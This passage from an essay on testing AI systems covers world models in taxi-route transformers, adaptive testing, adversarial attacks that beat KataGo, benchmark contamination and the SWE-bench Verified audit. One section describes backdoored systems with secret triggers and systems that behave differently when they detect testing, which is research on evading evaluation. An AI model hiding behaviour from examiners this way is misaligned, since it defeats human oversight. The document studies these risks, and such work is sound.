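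These rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and may be much lower for current ones, but more recent models have still had trouble with definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice altered technical definitions. All the models missed 69 of them, including a definition of "conversational system" that no longer said the conversation is between the user and the system. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such subtle changes hard to notice. Subtlety is a weaker excuse for one failure by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that pages are loaded into main memory "only when they are referenced", which was the element missing from the definition, and then accepted the definition as correct.

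### The map behind the taxi rides

The potemkin study relied on human judgement to decide which answers were right, but a street map gives a clearer standard. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the potemkin study, tested whether models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan had learned the layout of the streets. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch only on routes, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "south-east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and another from random walks.

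All three models looked excellent on ordinary tests. Nearly 100 per cent of their next turns were legal, meaning that a street ran in that direction. The shortest-route model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data.

But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold up to 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. As with the lock, two states may respond the same way to the next input and differ only after a longer sequence.

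They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-route model scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect. If two routes lead to different corners, some directions should be possible from only one of them. The random-route model found nearly all of these differences, and the shortest-route model found about a fifth.

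Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that best fit each model's routes. The map for the random-route model had streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

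Detours harmed the shortest-route model far more than the random-route model. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With 10 per cent of turns replaced, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-route model, the source of the famous impossible map, still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

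Later work tried to train better models for the same task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model on random routes to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The reconstructed map was more consistent with the real one, and the model performed better under detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained a model on the shortest routes to predict several turns at once, and also reports better performance under detours.

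Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the original random-route model and found that it contained a highly accurate map of Manhattan, which it used to choose its turns. Its errors came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position on the map, especially on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. Strengthening the internal signal for the taxi's position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

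Different rules can therefore give the same wrong answers too. The strange routes could have come from a model with an incoherent map or from one that had a good map but sometimes tracked its position incorrectly, and Vafa and colleagues chose the wrong explanation for the random-route model. Their score for continuations had the same weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same corner, and the model placed the taxi at the right corner every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

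The original verdict has held up better for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position from the shortest-route model at only 12.7 per cent of intersections, compared with 99.6 per cent for the random-route model. Three models with nearly perfect scores on legal turns can therefore differ greatly in what they have learned. These models were trained only on routes, so the results don't show how well a current language model has learned Manhattan's street layout.

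### Do simpler rules deserve more credence?

Nobody thinks the pupil is following quus. The natural reply to underdetermination is that addition is simpler, and that we should believe the simplest rule that fits until we have a reason not to. All learning from experience depends on something like this principle. Without it, we could not conclude from any number of correct sums that the next is likely to be correct.

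A standard way to make the reply precise is to give each rule a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of its shortest description. If quus takes 20 more bits to describe than addition, because of the clause about 57, addition starts out favored by about a million to one. Correct answers with small numbers leave these odds unchanged because both rules predict them, so the preference for addition comes entirely from the starting weights.

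Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that one explanation covering many cases is better than a separate explanation for each. For example, a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many directions and past various obstacles probably has some internal representation of where the feeder is. We could instead describe what its muscles and nerves do on each route, but that would give us a long list of alternatives rather than a single explanation. Yetman adds that the explanation must also be informative, because otherwise "what happens, happens" would be the best explanation of everything.

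One problem with appealing to simplicity is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short word for quus and none for plus, addition would be the rule that needs an awkward exception. Changing the language can change the lengths only by a limited amount, but that limit may well be more than 20 bits. This seems to me less worrying for an examiner than for a philosopher, because quus would look contrived in any language that people or programmers use.

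A more practical problem is that machines often do follow rules that look contrived. Many computer programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and in that format 2,147,483,647 + 1 commonly comes out as −2,147,483,648. Such a program gives the same answers as addition for every sum that most people will ever enter, but gives different answers past a definite point, much as quus does. Someone who judges only by the answers and prefers simple rules will not expect this, though it is predictable from how computers store numbers.

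The taxi models show the limits of preferring the simplest explanation. The Manhattan data contain 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, so a map is a far shorter explanation of millions of correct routes than a list of those routes. Judging by their legal turns, an examiner who preferred the simplest explanation would have credited all three models with a map. She would have been right about the random-route model, although its behaviour later misled the people who built it, but wrong about the shortest-route model, which had never needed to recover from a wrong turn in training. On Yetman's argument, a unified explanation is justified when it covers behaviour that persists under changed conditions. The examiner would therefore have no reason to keep crediting the shortest-route model with a map, because its behaviour broke down when one turn in every hundred was random.

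## Choosing each question in the light of the last answer

Vafa and colleagues found the taxi model's weakness by trying detours. More ordinary routes would not have exposed it. An examiner who reads each answer before choosing the next question may find such weaknesses much faster than one who draws questions at random. Shieber thought this could make errors rarer. How much rarer depends on how much the examiner can learn from one answer about the others.

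### Halving the range

Suppose a system adds up short lists of numbers correctly but fails on every list beyond a certain length. The examiner knows that the failures begin at some length between 1 and 1,024 and wants to find that length. She first tries a list of 512 numbers. If the answer is right, the failures begin above 512, and if it is wrong, they begin at 512 or below. Either way, 512 possibilities remain. The next question leaves 256, and after ten questions only one is left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

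If the examiner fixed her questions in advance, she would need 1,023 of them. A system that first fails at 700 and one that first fails at 701 differ only on lists of 700 numbers, so she has to include that length, and the same is true for every other pair of consecutive lengths. If she chose questions at random, she would need about 1,500 on average to establish that the failures begin at 700, because she has to draw both 699 and 700.

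All of this gain comes from the assumption that a system which can add 512 numbers can add any shorter list. Suppose the system fails on lists of 300 to 310 numbers, and then on all lists of 700 or more. The examiner tests lists of 512, 768, 640, 704 and so on, but none shorter than 512. She correctly reports that the system fails from 700 onwards, but misses the failures between 300 and 310.

Chance errors also distort the result more than they would in a random test. If the system gets the first question wrong by chance, the examiner tests only lengths up to 512, gets only right answers after that, and reports that the failures begin at 512. She could guard against this by asking each question several times, but educational testers have a method that needs fewer questions and treats every answer as uncertain evidence.

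### Computerised adaptive testing

The method relies on item response theory, a statistical model of how people answer test questions, or "items". In the two-parameter version, a test-taker has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

When a test-taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the probability is 73 per cent for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 88 per cent for an item with a discrimination of 2. Discrimination therefore measures how sharply an item separates test-takers whose ability is just below its difficulty from those whose ability is just above it.

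An examiner learns little from an answer she could have predicted. If *p* is the probability of a right answer and *a* is the item's discrimination, the information the item provides about ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. For an item with a discrimination of 2, the information is 1 when the item's difficulty matches the ability of the person tested. For someone two units more able, *p* is 98 per cent and the information is only 0.07, so replacing one well-matched item takes about 14 of these easy ones. The typical error in the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five well-matched items reduce it to 0.2, while twenty-five easy ones leave it at about 0.75.

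An adaptive test repeats the same few steps, which *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out for tests of AI safety. The software picks the unused item that gives the most information at the current estimate of ability, records the answer, and updates the estimate. It stops when it reaches the maximum number of items or the estimate is precise enough. Because it keeps choosing items that the test-taker has about an even chance of getting right, weak and strong test-takers may both get roughly half their answers correct. A pass mark of 75 per cent would therefore make no sense, and the result depends instead on how difficult the items were.

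Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. They then tested six other models, each at between 61 and 94 points during its training. One of their measures was how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. The table shows how many places the predicted rank was off by on average, so lower is better. The middle column is for random items scored with item response theory, to separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of choosing the items.

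| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement in prediction came from the scoring, while choosing the items adaptively mainly made the results steadier. On a measure of how much a model's score fluctuated from one point in training to the next, a hundred random items gave 19.8 with ordinary scoring and 17.8 with item response theory, while a hundred adaptive items gave 6.1. Even fifty adaptive items gave better predictions and steadier results than the percentage correct on the whole benchmark. The best number of items also varied. On one benchmark, a model needed about 20 items to reach a set precision early in training and more than 80 midway through.

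These reductions are large, but they concern the ranking of models along a scale. Much like the assumption about list lengths, the scale assumes that a single number can account for a model's chances on every item in the benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues gave each benchmark its own scale because a single scale for all six gave misleading results. For example, the scores of a model called Amber-6.7B fell during training on a benchmark called TruthfulQA, suggesting that it had become less truthful. Its estimated ability on the combined scale rose, however, because the method gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

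The same preference could hide the sort of weakness a sceptic about reasoning is looking for. If strong models unexpectedly fail an item, its estimated discrimination is low, and the software avoids it. This is often useful, because many items with low discrimination have wrong answer keys. In tests of a hundred items, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled items when the items were chosen adaptively and 0.75 when they were chosen at random. But a sound item can also have low discrimination if strong models share a blind spot. The software also asks few easy questions once a model has done well on hard ones, so it would probably miss a model that solves olympiad problems but fails at simple sums.

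The method also can't distinguish well between new models that are better than all 102 existing ones, because it treats all items that none of those 102 solved as equally difficult. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating it regularly with new results.

### The opponent that beat KataGo

An examiner who is looking for a blind spot, rather than measuring ability, should choose the questions most likely to make the system fail. The best-known success of this approach is in the board game Go, where two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

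*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo, published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program improves on these suggestions by searching through possible continuations.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program planned its moves by running KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could see the network's estimates for any position but not its parameters, which gave them slightly more access than black-box testing allows. A program that loses every game learns little about which moves are promising, so the attackers started with early, weak versions of KataGo. As their program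 began to win, they moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more.

Without search, KataGo sometimes passed too early, which ended the game while its opponent was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The attacking program found this weakness first and won 99.9 per cent of its games by exploiting it. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the same attacking program lost all 1,000 games. So they repeated the whole search for weaknesses against the repaired KataGo.

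This time the attacking program learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo was much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Human amateurs could nevertheless beat the attacker, because it played badly apart from this one tactic.

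A Go expert on the team studied the game records and learned to set the same trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

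### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had 0.08 per cent of its training games start in positions where an opponent was setting the trap. By May 2023 the original attacking program won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the repaired versions. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47 per cent of 400 games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

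Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the KataGo developers' own continued training on trap positions. A new attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. Another found a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The developers added both attacks to the training, but a third attacker, using a larger ring, won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

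For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move and 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. For the third repair, they trained a strong program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which failed on large groups. An attacker beat the vision transformer program in 78 per cent of games, again by capturing rings.

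They concluded that it takes little effort to defend against any one fixed attack, but much more to defend against an attacker who can adapt. This account covers KataGo only up to May 2024, and later versions may have done better.

### Could KataGo play Go?

The rings disprove the claim that no human could beat KataGo, but not the claim that it would win nearly all its games against people who simply tried to play well. Whether they disprove its competence depends on which positions the claim of competence covers and how much weight each position gets. If the claim covers only positions that come up in ordinary games, these rings are so rare that they hardly matter. But a Go player can steer the game towards any position he can reach, so a claim that KataGo plays better than people against every opponent has to include the positions a hostile opponent would choose, and its losses in those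 positions show that this claim is false.

The 97.3 per cent figure measures how reliably an opponent can trigger KataGo's weakness on purpose. An examiner who finds a failure this way still needs a sample of ordinary games to estimate how often it occurs when nobody is trying to cause it.

The rings are stronger evidence against the claim that KataGo reasons. According to Tseng and colleagues, people can easily teach a novice to defend against the trap, and small variations in the ring, which were enough to defeat the retrained programs, hardly matter to a human player. This suggests that KataGo's network judged the safety of a group by a rule that agreed with the real one on ordinary shapes, much as quus agrees with addition on small numbers. Some of what KataGo does may still qualify as reasoning, because it also works through the consequences of moves, and the trap worked less often when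 it examined more of them. Its judgement of groups seems not to have carried over to large rings, and its search seems to have only partly made up for this.

### Failures without a pattern

The attackers in Go could use earlier results to guide later attacks, because weak versions of KataGo were easier to beat than strong ones and a trick that worked on one ring was a good starting point for the next. In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) instead imagines a system in which a scrambling function scatters failures over a fraction *e* of all possible inputs, so that results on some inputs don't help predict the result on another. Each new question then hits a failure with probability *e*, however the examiner chooses it. The chance that *m* questions hit at least one failure is therefore at most *m* times *e*.

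Choosing each question in the light of the last answer doesn't help the examiner find a first failure. Until she finds one, every answer she gets is right, and a right answer gives her no clue about where to look next, so she could just as well have written the whole list of questions in advance.

If the system fails on one input in 10,000 and the examiner asks 1,000 questions, she has at most a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure, whatever her strategy. With random questions the chance is 9.5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance with random questions, she would need to ask about 30,000.

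The list-adding system shows how much the pattern of failures matters. When all its failures lay beyond a single point, ten questions were enough to find that point among 1,024 lengths. If it instead failed at only one of those lengths, chosen at random, ten questions would find the failure about 1 per cent of the time.

Srivastava also asks how badly an examiner may misjudge the risk of using a system, where risk is the average harm on a scale from 0 to 1. He first considers a passive examiner, who draws *m* questions at random from a fixed source. He compares a safe system with an unsafe one that differs only in failing on certain inputs, and each failure adds harm *L*. Those inputs make up at most a fraction *e* of the source but at least a larger fraction *d* of the inputs in real use, so the two systems will usually look identical in the test. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating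 the risk must be wrong by an average of at least (*dL*/4)(1 − *e*)ᵐ for at least one of the two systems. With *e* and *m* as before, *d* equal to one half and *L* equal to 1, this minimum average error is about 0.11.

His corresponding bound for an adaptive examiner is (*eL*/4)(1 − *me*), which with the same numbers is only about 0.00002. It is this small because failures scattered by the scrambling function are, on average, as rare in use as they are in the test. An examiner who misses these real failures may still estimate the everyday risk fairly accurately, so the adaptive result is strong on finding failures but weak on estimating harm.

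A system will fail much more often in use than in testing only if something in use triggers the failures more often. In Go, that was a hostile opponent. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct an extreme case, in which someone with a secret key can trigger the failure every time, while an examiner without the key has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers it in any feasible number of questions. The proof depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the examiner being unable to compute the function that the system uses to recognise its triggers. A system that could tell when it was being tested would create a similar gap without a key.

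One of Srivastava's everyday examples is much less of a problem for an adaptive examiner. A company tests a self-driving car on data with hardly any snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region. Questions drawn at random from the same data will rarely show how the car handles snow, but an examiner who thinks of snow can ask about it directly.

Srivastava says that his systems are worst cases and that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave like this. The Go results are only weak evidence that real failures come in patterns. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, but an attacker that learns from its earlier attempts can find only failures that those attempts lead it toward. If KataGo also had scattered failures, these experiments would probably have missed them.

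### What an unsuccessful search is worth

How an examiner found a failure doesn't matter if she can reproduce it. But the value of a search that finds nothing depends on whether it would have found a failure if there had been one. For example, after nine rounds of training, KataGo had beaten every earlier attacker, but this was poor evidence that it would resist the next one.

A short adaptive test can justify near-certainty if the examiner has independent grounds for an assumption that connects the answers. For the combination lock, the assumption was a maximum number of internal states. For the lists, it was that once failures begin, they never stop. Without such grounds, right answers to cleverly chosen questions do not establish a low failure rate, and she has to sample the rest of the range as well.

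The examiner who found that failures begin at 700 could test 200 random lengths below 700. If the system also failed at lengths from 300 to 310, she would discover the gap about 96 per cent of the time. If it failed at only one length below 700, she would need about 2,100 random questions to be nearly as confident, so it would be better to try all 699 lengths once. But nobody can try every pair of ten-digit numbers. If a machine gave wrong products for one such pair in a billion, without any pattern, it would pass a test of a million questions at least 99.9 per cent of the time, however the examiner chose them.

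## Memorised answers and contaminated benchmarks

An examiner misses a rare failure when she asks too few questions or the wrong ones. A leaked test causes the opposite problem. Because her questions were in the system's training data, the system may do well on exactly those questions and badly on others.

Sceptics about benchmark scores argue that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A system that had stored these would pass without working anything out, so the sceptics conclude that the pass is no evidence that the system reasons.

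A published benchmark is small enough to store, so the limits that rule out a complete table of conversations don't apply to it. GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, has 1,319 test questions. If each question and its worked solution together take 500 characters, the whole test is about 660 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the storage in a model with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits.

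The conclusion is right if the leak would let an incompetent system pass about as often as a competent one. Suppose an incompetent system would pass 95 per cent of the time and a competent one 99 per cent. An examiner who gave the system a 50 per cent chance of being competent before the test should raise that only to 51 per cent after a pass. But the leak isn't evidence of incompetence either, since the system might have been able to pass without it.

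The argument also holds only if the model stored the copies, but a copy in the training data may leave hardly any trace in the model. How much a copy helps depends on how often it occurred and how closely it matches the test.

### When practice becomes contamination

Suppose a test includes the question "Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many whole eggs does she have?" If this question and its answer, 31, are in the training data, a model can pass by reproducing the answer. A translation or a paraphrase about three dozen eggs can help in the same way, but a developer who searches the training data for matching strings will miss it. The training data may instead contain a question about 4 boxes of 6 pencils, 3 of them lost, which shares only the template. Its answer is useless for the egg question, but a model that has learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the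 third will get both questions right. The training data may also contain thousands of other word problems, some of which need multiplication and subtraction.

Practising on the thousands of other problems is not cheating, since that is how pupils learn arithmetic. A reasonable criterion is that training contaminates a test if it raises the score on the test's questions more than on other questions in the range that the claim covers. The test questions then no longer represent that range.

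On this definition, the same training can undermine one claim but not another. A model that practises multiplying two numbers and subtracting a third is learning to solve problems of that kind, so the practice doesn't undermine the claim that it can solve them. But if the claim is about school arithmetic in general and the test reuses thirty templates, practising those thirty makes the score misleading. A model that applies a learned template to new numbers also meets the working definition of reasoning, though only for a narrow kind of problem.

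### Detecting a leak from outside

Developers can search their training data for test questions, but outsiders usually can't, because many companies keep the data secret. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test that needs only the probabilities a model gives to text. The questions in a benchmark file are usually in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason for a model that was never trained on the file to give that order a higher probability than any other. Training on the file may make the published order more probable, because training raises the probability of the actual next token, including the first token of the next question.

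In the simplest version, the examiner computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and then in many shuffled orders. Without contamination, the published order would be more probable than all 99 of 99 random shuffles only once in a hundred times. Very strong evidence requires far more shuffles, and reducing the chance of a false alarm to 2 in 10¹¹ would take tens of billions.

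Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into blocks, typically 50. For GSM8K this gives 19 blocks of 27 questions and 31 blocks of 26. For each block, they take the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the published order and subtract the average logarithm for shuffled versions. Without contamination, these differences should average about zero. Suppose they average 2, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average is 5/√50, or 0.71, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero. An uncontaminated model would produce a result at least this high about 3 times in 1,000. That probability is the p-value, and a small p-value is evidence of contamination.

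To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text to which they had added ten test sets, each between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that occurred at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. It detected none of the three that occurred once, whose p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

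Oren and colleagues then tested public models on public benchmarks. For GSM8K, the p-value was 0.59 for Llama 2 7B and 0.51 for Mistral 7B, so there was no sign of a leak. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of easy science questions. They treat this result with caution. With about thirty combinations of model and benchmark, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

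*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks, with much more alarming results. At a threshold of 0.001, it flagged every open model tested except the basic version of Google's Gemma. Some of these flags may be false alarms. A reading-comprehension set may list all the questions about one passage together, and a model would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it had never been trained on the file. The basic Gemma result is some evidence against this explanation, since a naturally sensible order should have caused that model to be flagged too.

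A clean result doesn't rule out contamination. The method misses a file that occurred only once, though Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single copy barely affected scores. It also misses paraphrases, translations and questions scattered across web forums, because none of these preserve the order of the file. Many companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities that the method needs. A positive result shows that the file was in the training data, but not that the model used it to answer.

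Another method is to give a model the first part of a question and ask for the rest. Mathematical skill doesn't help, because the first part of a word problem doesn't determine the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed about 55 per cent of them word for word, compared with about 4 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none word for word.

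The leak misled researchers about how to train models. Several studies had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when training rewarded them at random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the earlier training probably improved scores by making the models recall solutions they had already memorised.

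### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI systems that write software. It contains 500 tasks based on real faults in twelve public programming projects. For each task, the system receives a report of the fault and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check the result.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). Some tasks had hidden tests that accepted only one way of fixing the fault, while others had tests that checked for things the description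 never mentioned. One task, for example, came from a change that had repaired three faults, but the task's description covered only one.

These 82 tasks make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. A system that solved every other task and failed all of these would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Faulty tasks can therefore explain much of the slowdown in progress.

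They also provided a way to detect leaks. If a hidden test requires a function with a particular name, and the task description doesn't give that name, programming skill alone won't reliably produce it. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning trace, GPT-5.2 mentioned this parameter and correctly connected it with version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. A programmer familiar with that later version could have done the same, so this doesn't prove that the model had memorised the benchmark. But the model passed because it used information about a later version of Django, which is not the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

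OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. It gave its model GPT-5 the description, hidden tests and original human fix for each task, and had it question three other models over 15 turns, adapting its questions to their replies. Since GPT-5 had the answers, it could have given them away, as the people questioning the horse Clever Hans did. Another model checked the apparent successes for such giveaways, and people reviewed the clearest cases. From a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a programmer had added to fix one fault. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix from the task's identification number alone.

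All three models had clearly stored parts of the benchmark, but it is less clear how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, and that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but it doesn't estimate how large the effect is. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's suspicious successes were due to its training data, removing them would lower its score by 6.2 percentage points. That is about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, but a small part of its total score. Stored fixes may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

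The audit recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same method found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### Changing the questions

If a system has memorised the answers, it should do worse when someone changes the questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models on GSM1k, a new test they wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops.

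The Mistral models were among those that did worse on the new questions, yet the test based on question order had found no evidence of contamination for Mistral 7B on GSM8K. These results are compatible because the model's training data may have included rewritten versions of the questions, or problems designed to resemble them, and neither would preserve the original order.

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed. They fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one question, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five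 small ones. This is a failure of reasoning, but it need not come from leaked answers, because a pupil who had never seen the original question could make the same mistake.

These 2024 results are out of date. The best systems now solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, most of which are unpublished, so the results don't show that current systems fail when a number in a school problem is changed. A high score on GSM-Symbolic would also be weak evidence of reasoning today, because anyone can generate training problems from its published templates.

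Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) made a more drastic change in *None of the Others*. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that remembers the old answer can't select it, and has to reject all the other options instead. The researchers changed 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark, and 950 university entrance questions that had never been public. The table gives the percentage of right answers on the English versions for some of the models.

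| Model | Public, original | Public, altered | Private, original | Private, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

On average, models lost 57 per cent of their original score on the public questions and 50 per cent on the private ones. Sánchez Salido and colleagues regard the larger loss on public questions as a sign of contamination, and it may be. But the private questions should have been almost free of contamination, so most of the loss must have another cause.

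One likely cause is the new option itself. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that exam-setters often include "none of the others" but seldom make it the right answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9 per cent supports this, because random guessing among four options would average 25 per cent. The altered question is also harder, because it requires confidence that every other option is wrong, whereas someone can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by recognising one good option. This may lower people's scores too.

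The researchers also report larger losses on questions in their original language than on translations, which would be another sign of recall. Their figures barely support this claim. The average loss on the public questions is 57 per cent in the original English and 58 per cent in Spanish, and the average loss on the private questions is 50 per cent in both languages.

A drop in the score is therefore good evidence of memorised answers only when the altered questions are no harder than the originals and the drop is larger than on comparable questions that the system can't have seen. By that standard, these results suggest that leaks account for about 7 percentage points of the average model's 57 per cent loss, assuming that without leaks the change would have lowered scores on the public and private questions equally.

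### Memorising and reasoning at the same time

The sceptic assumes that a system either remembers an answer or reasons its way to it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "We are both knights." If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Now suppose Bob instead says, "At least one of us is a knave." If he were lying, both would be knights, but knights don't lie. So Bob is a knight and Ann is a knave. The small change in wording reverses the answer, but the method for finding it is the same.

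Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles, with two to eight people, and alters them so that the solution changes. They defined a memorisation score as the number of puzzles a model solves, minus the number of those it still solves after the change, divided by the total number of puzzles. If a model solves 95 out of 100 puzzles, and 45 of those also in changed form, its score is 0.5. A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score is a good sign only if the model does well on the original puzzles.

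The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. In one version, the models received only questions and final answers. Both memorised heavily, with scores of about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles they had trained on. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got almost everything wrong.

But training on puzzles of one size generally also improved performance on new puzzles of other sizes, including larger ones. Memorised solutions to three-person puzzles don't include the answers to five-person puzzles, and there are about 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles of the kind that Xie and colleagues used, too many to memorise, so the models must have learned something that carried over from one size to another.

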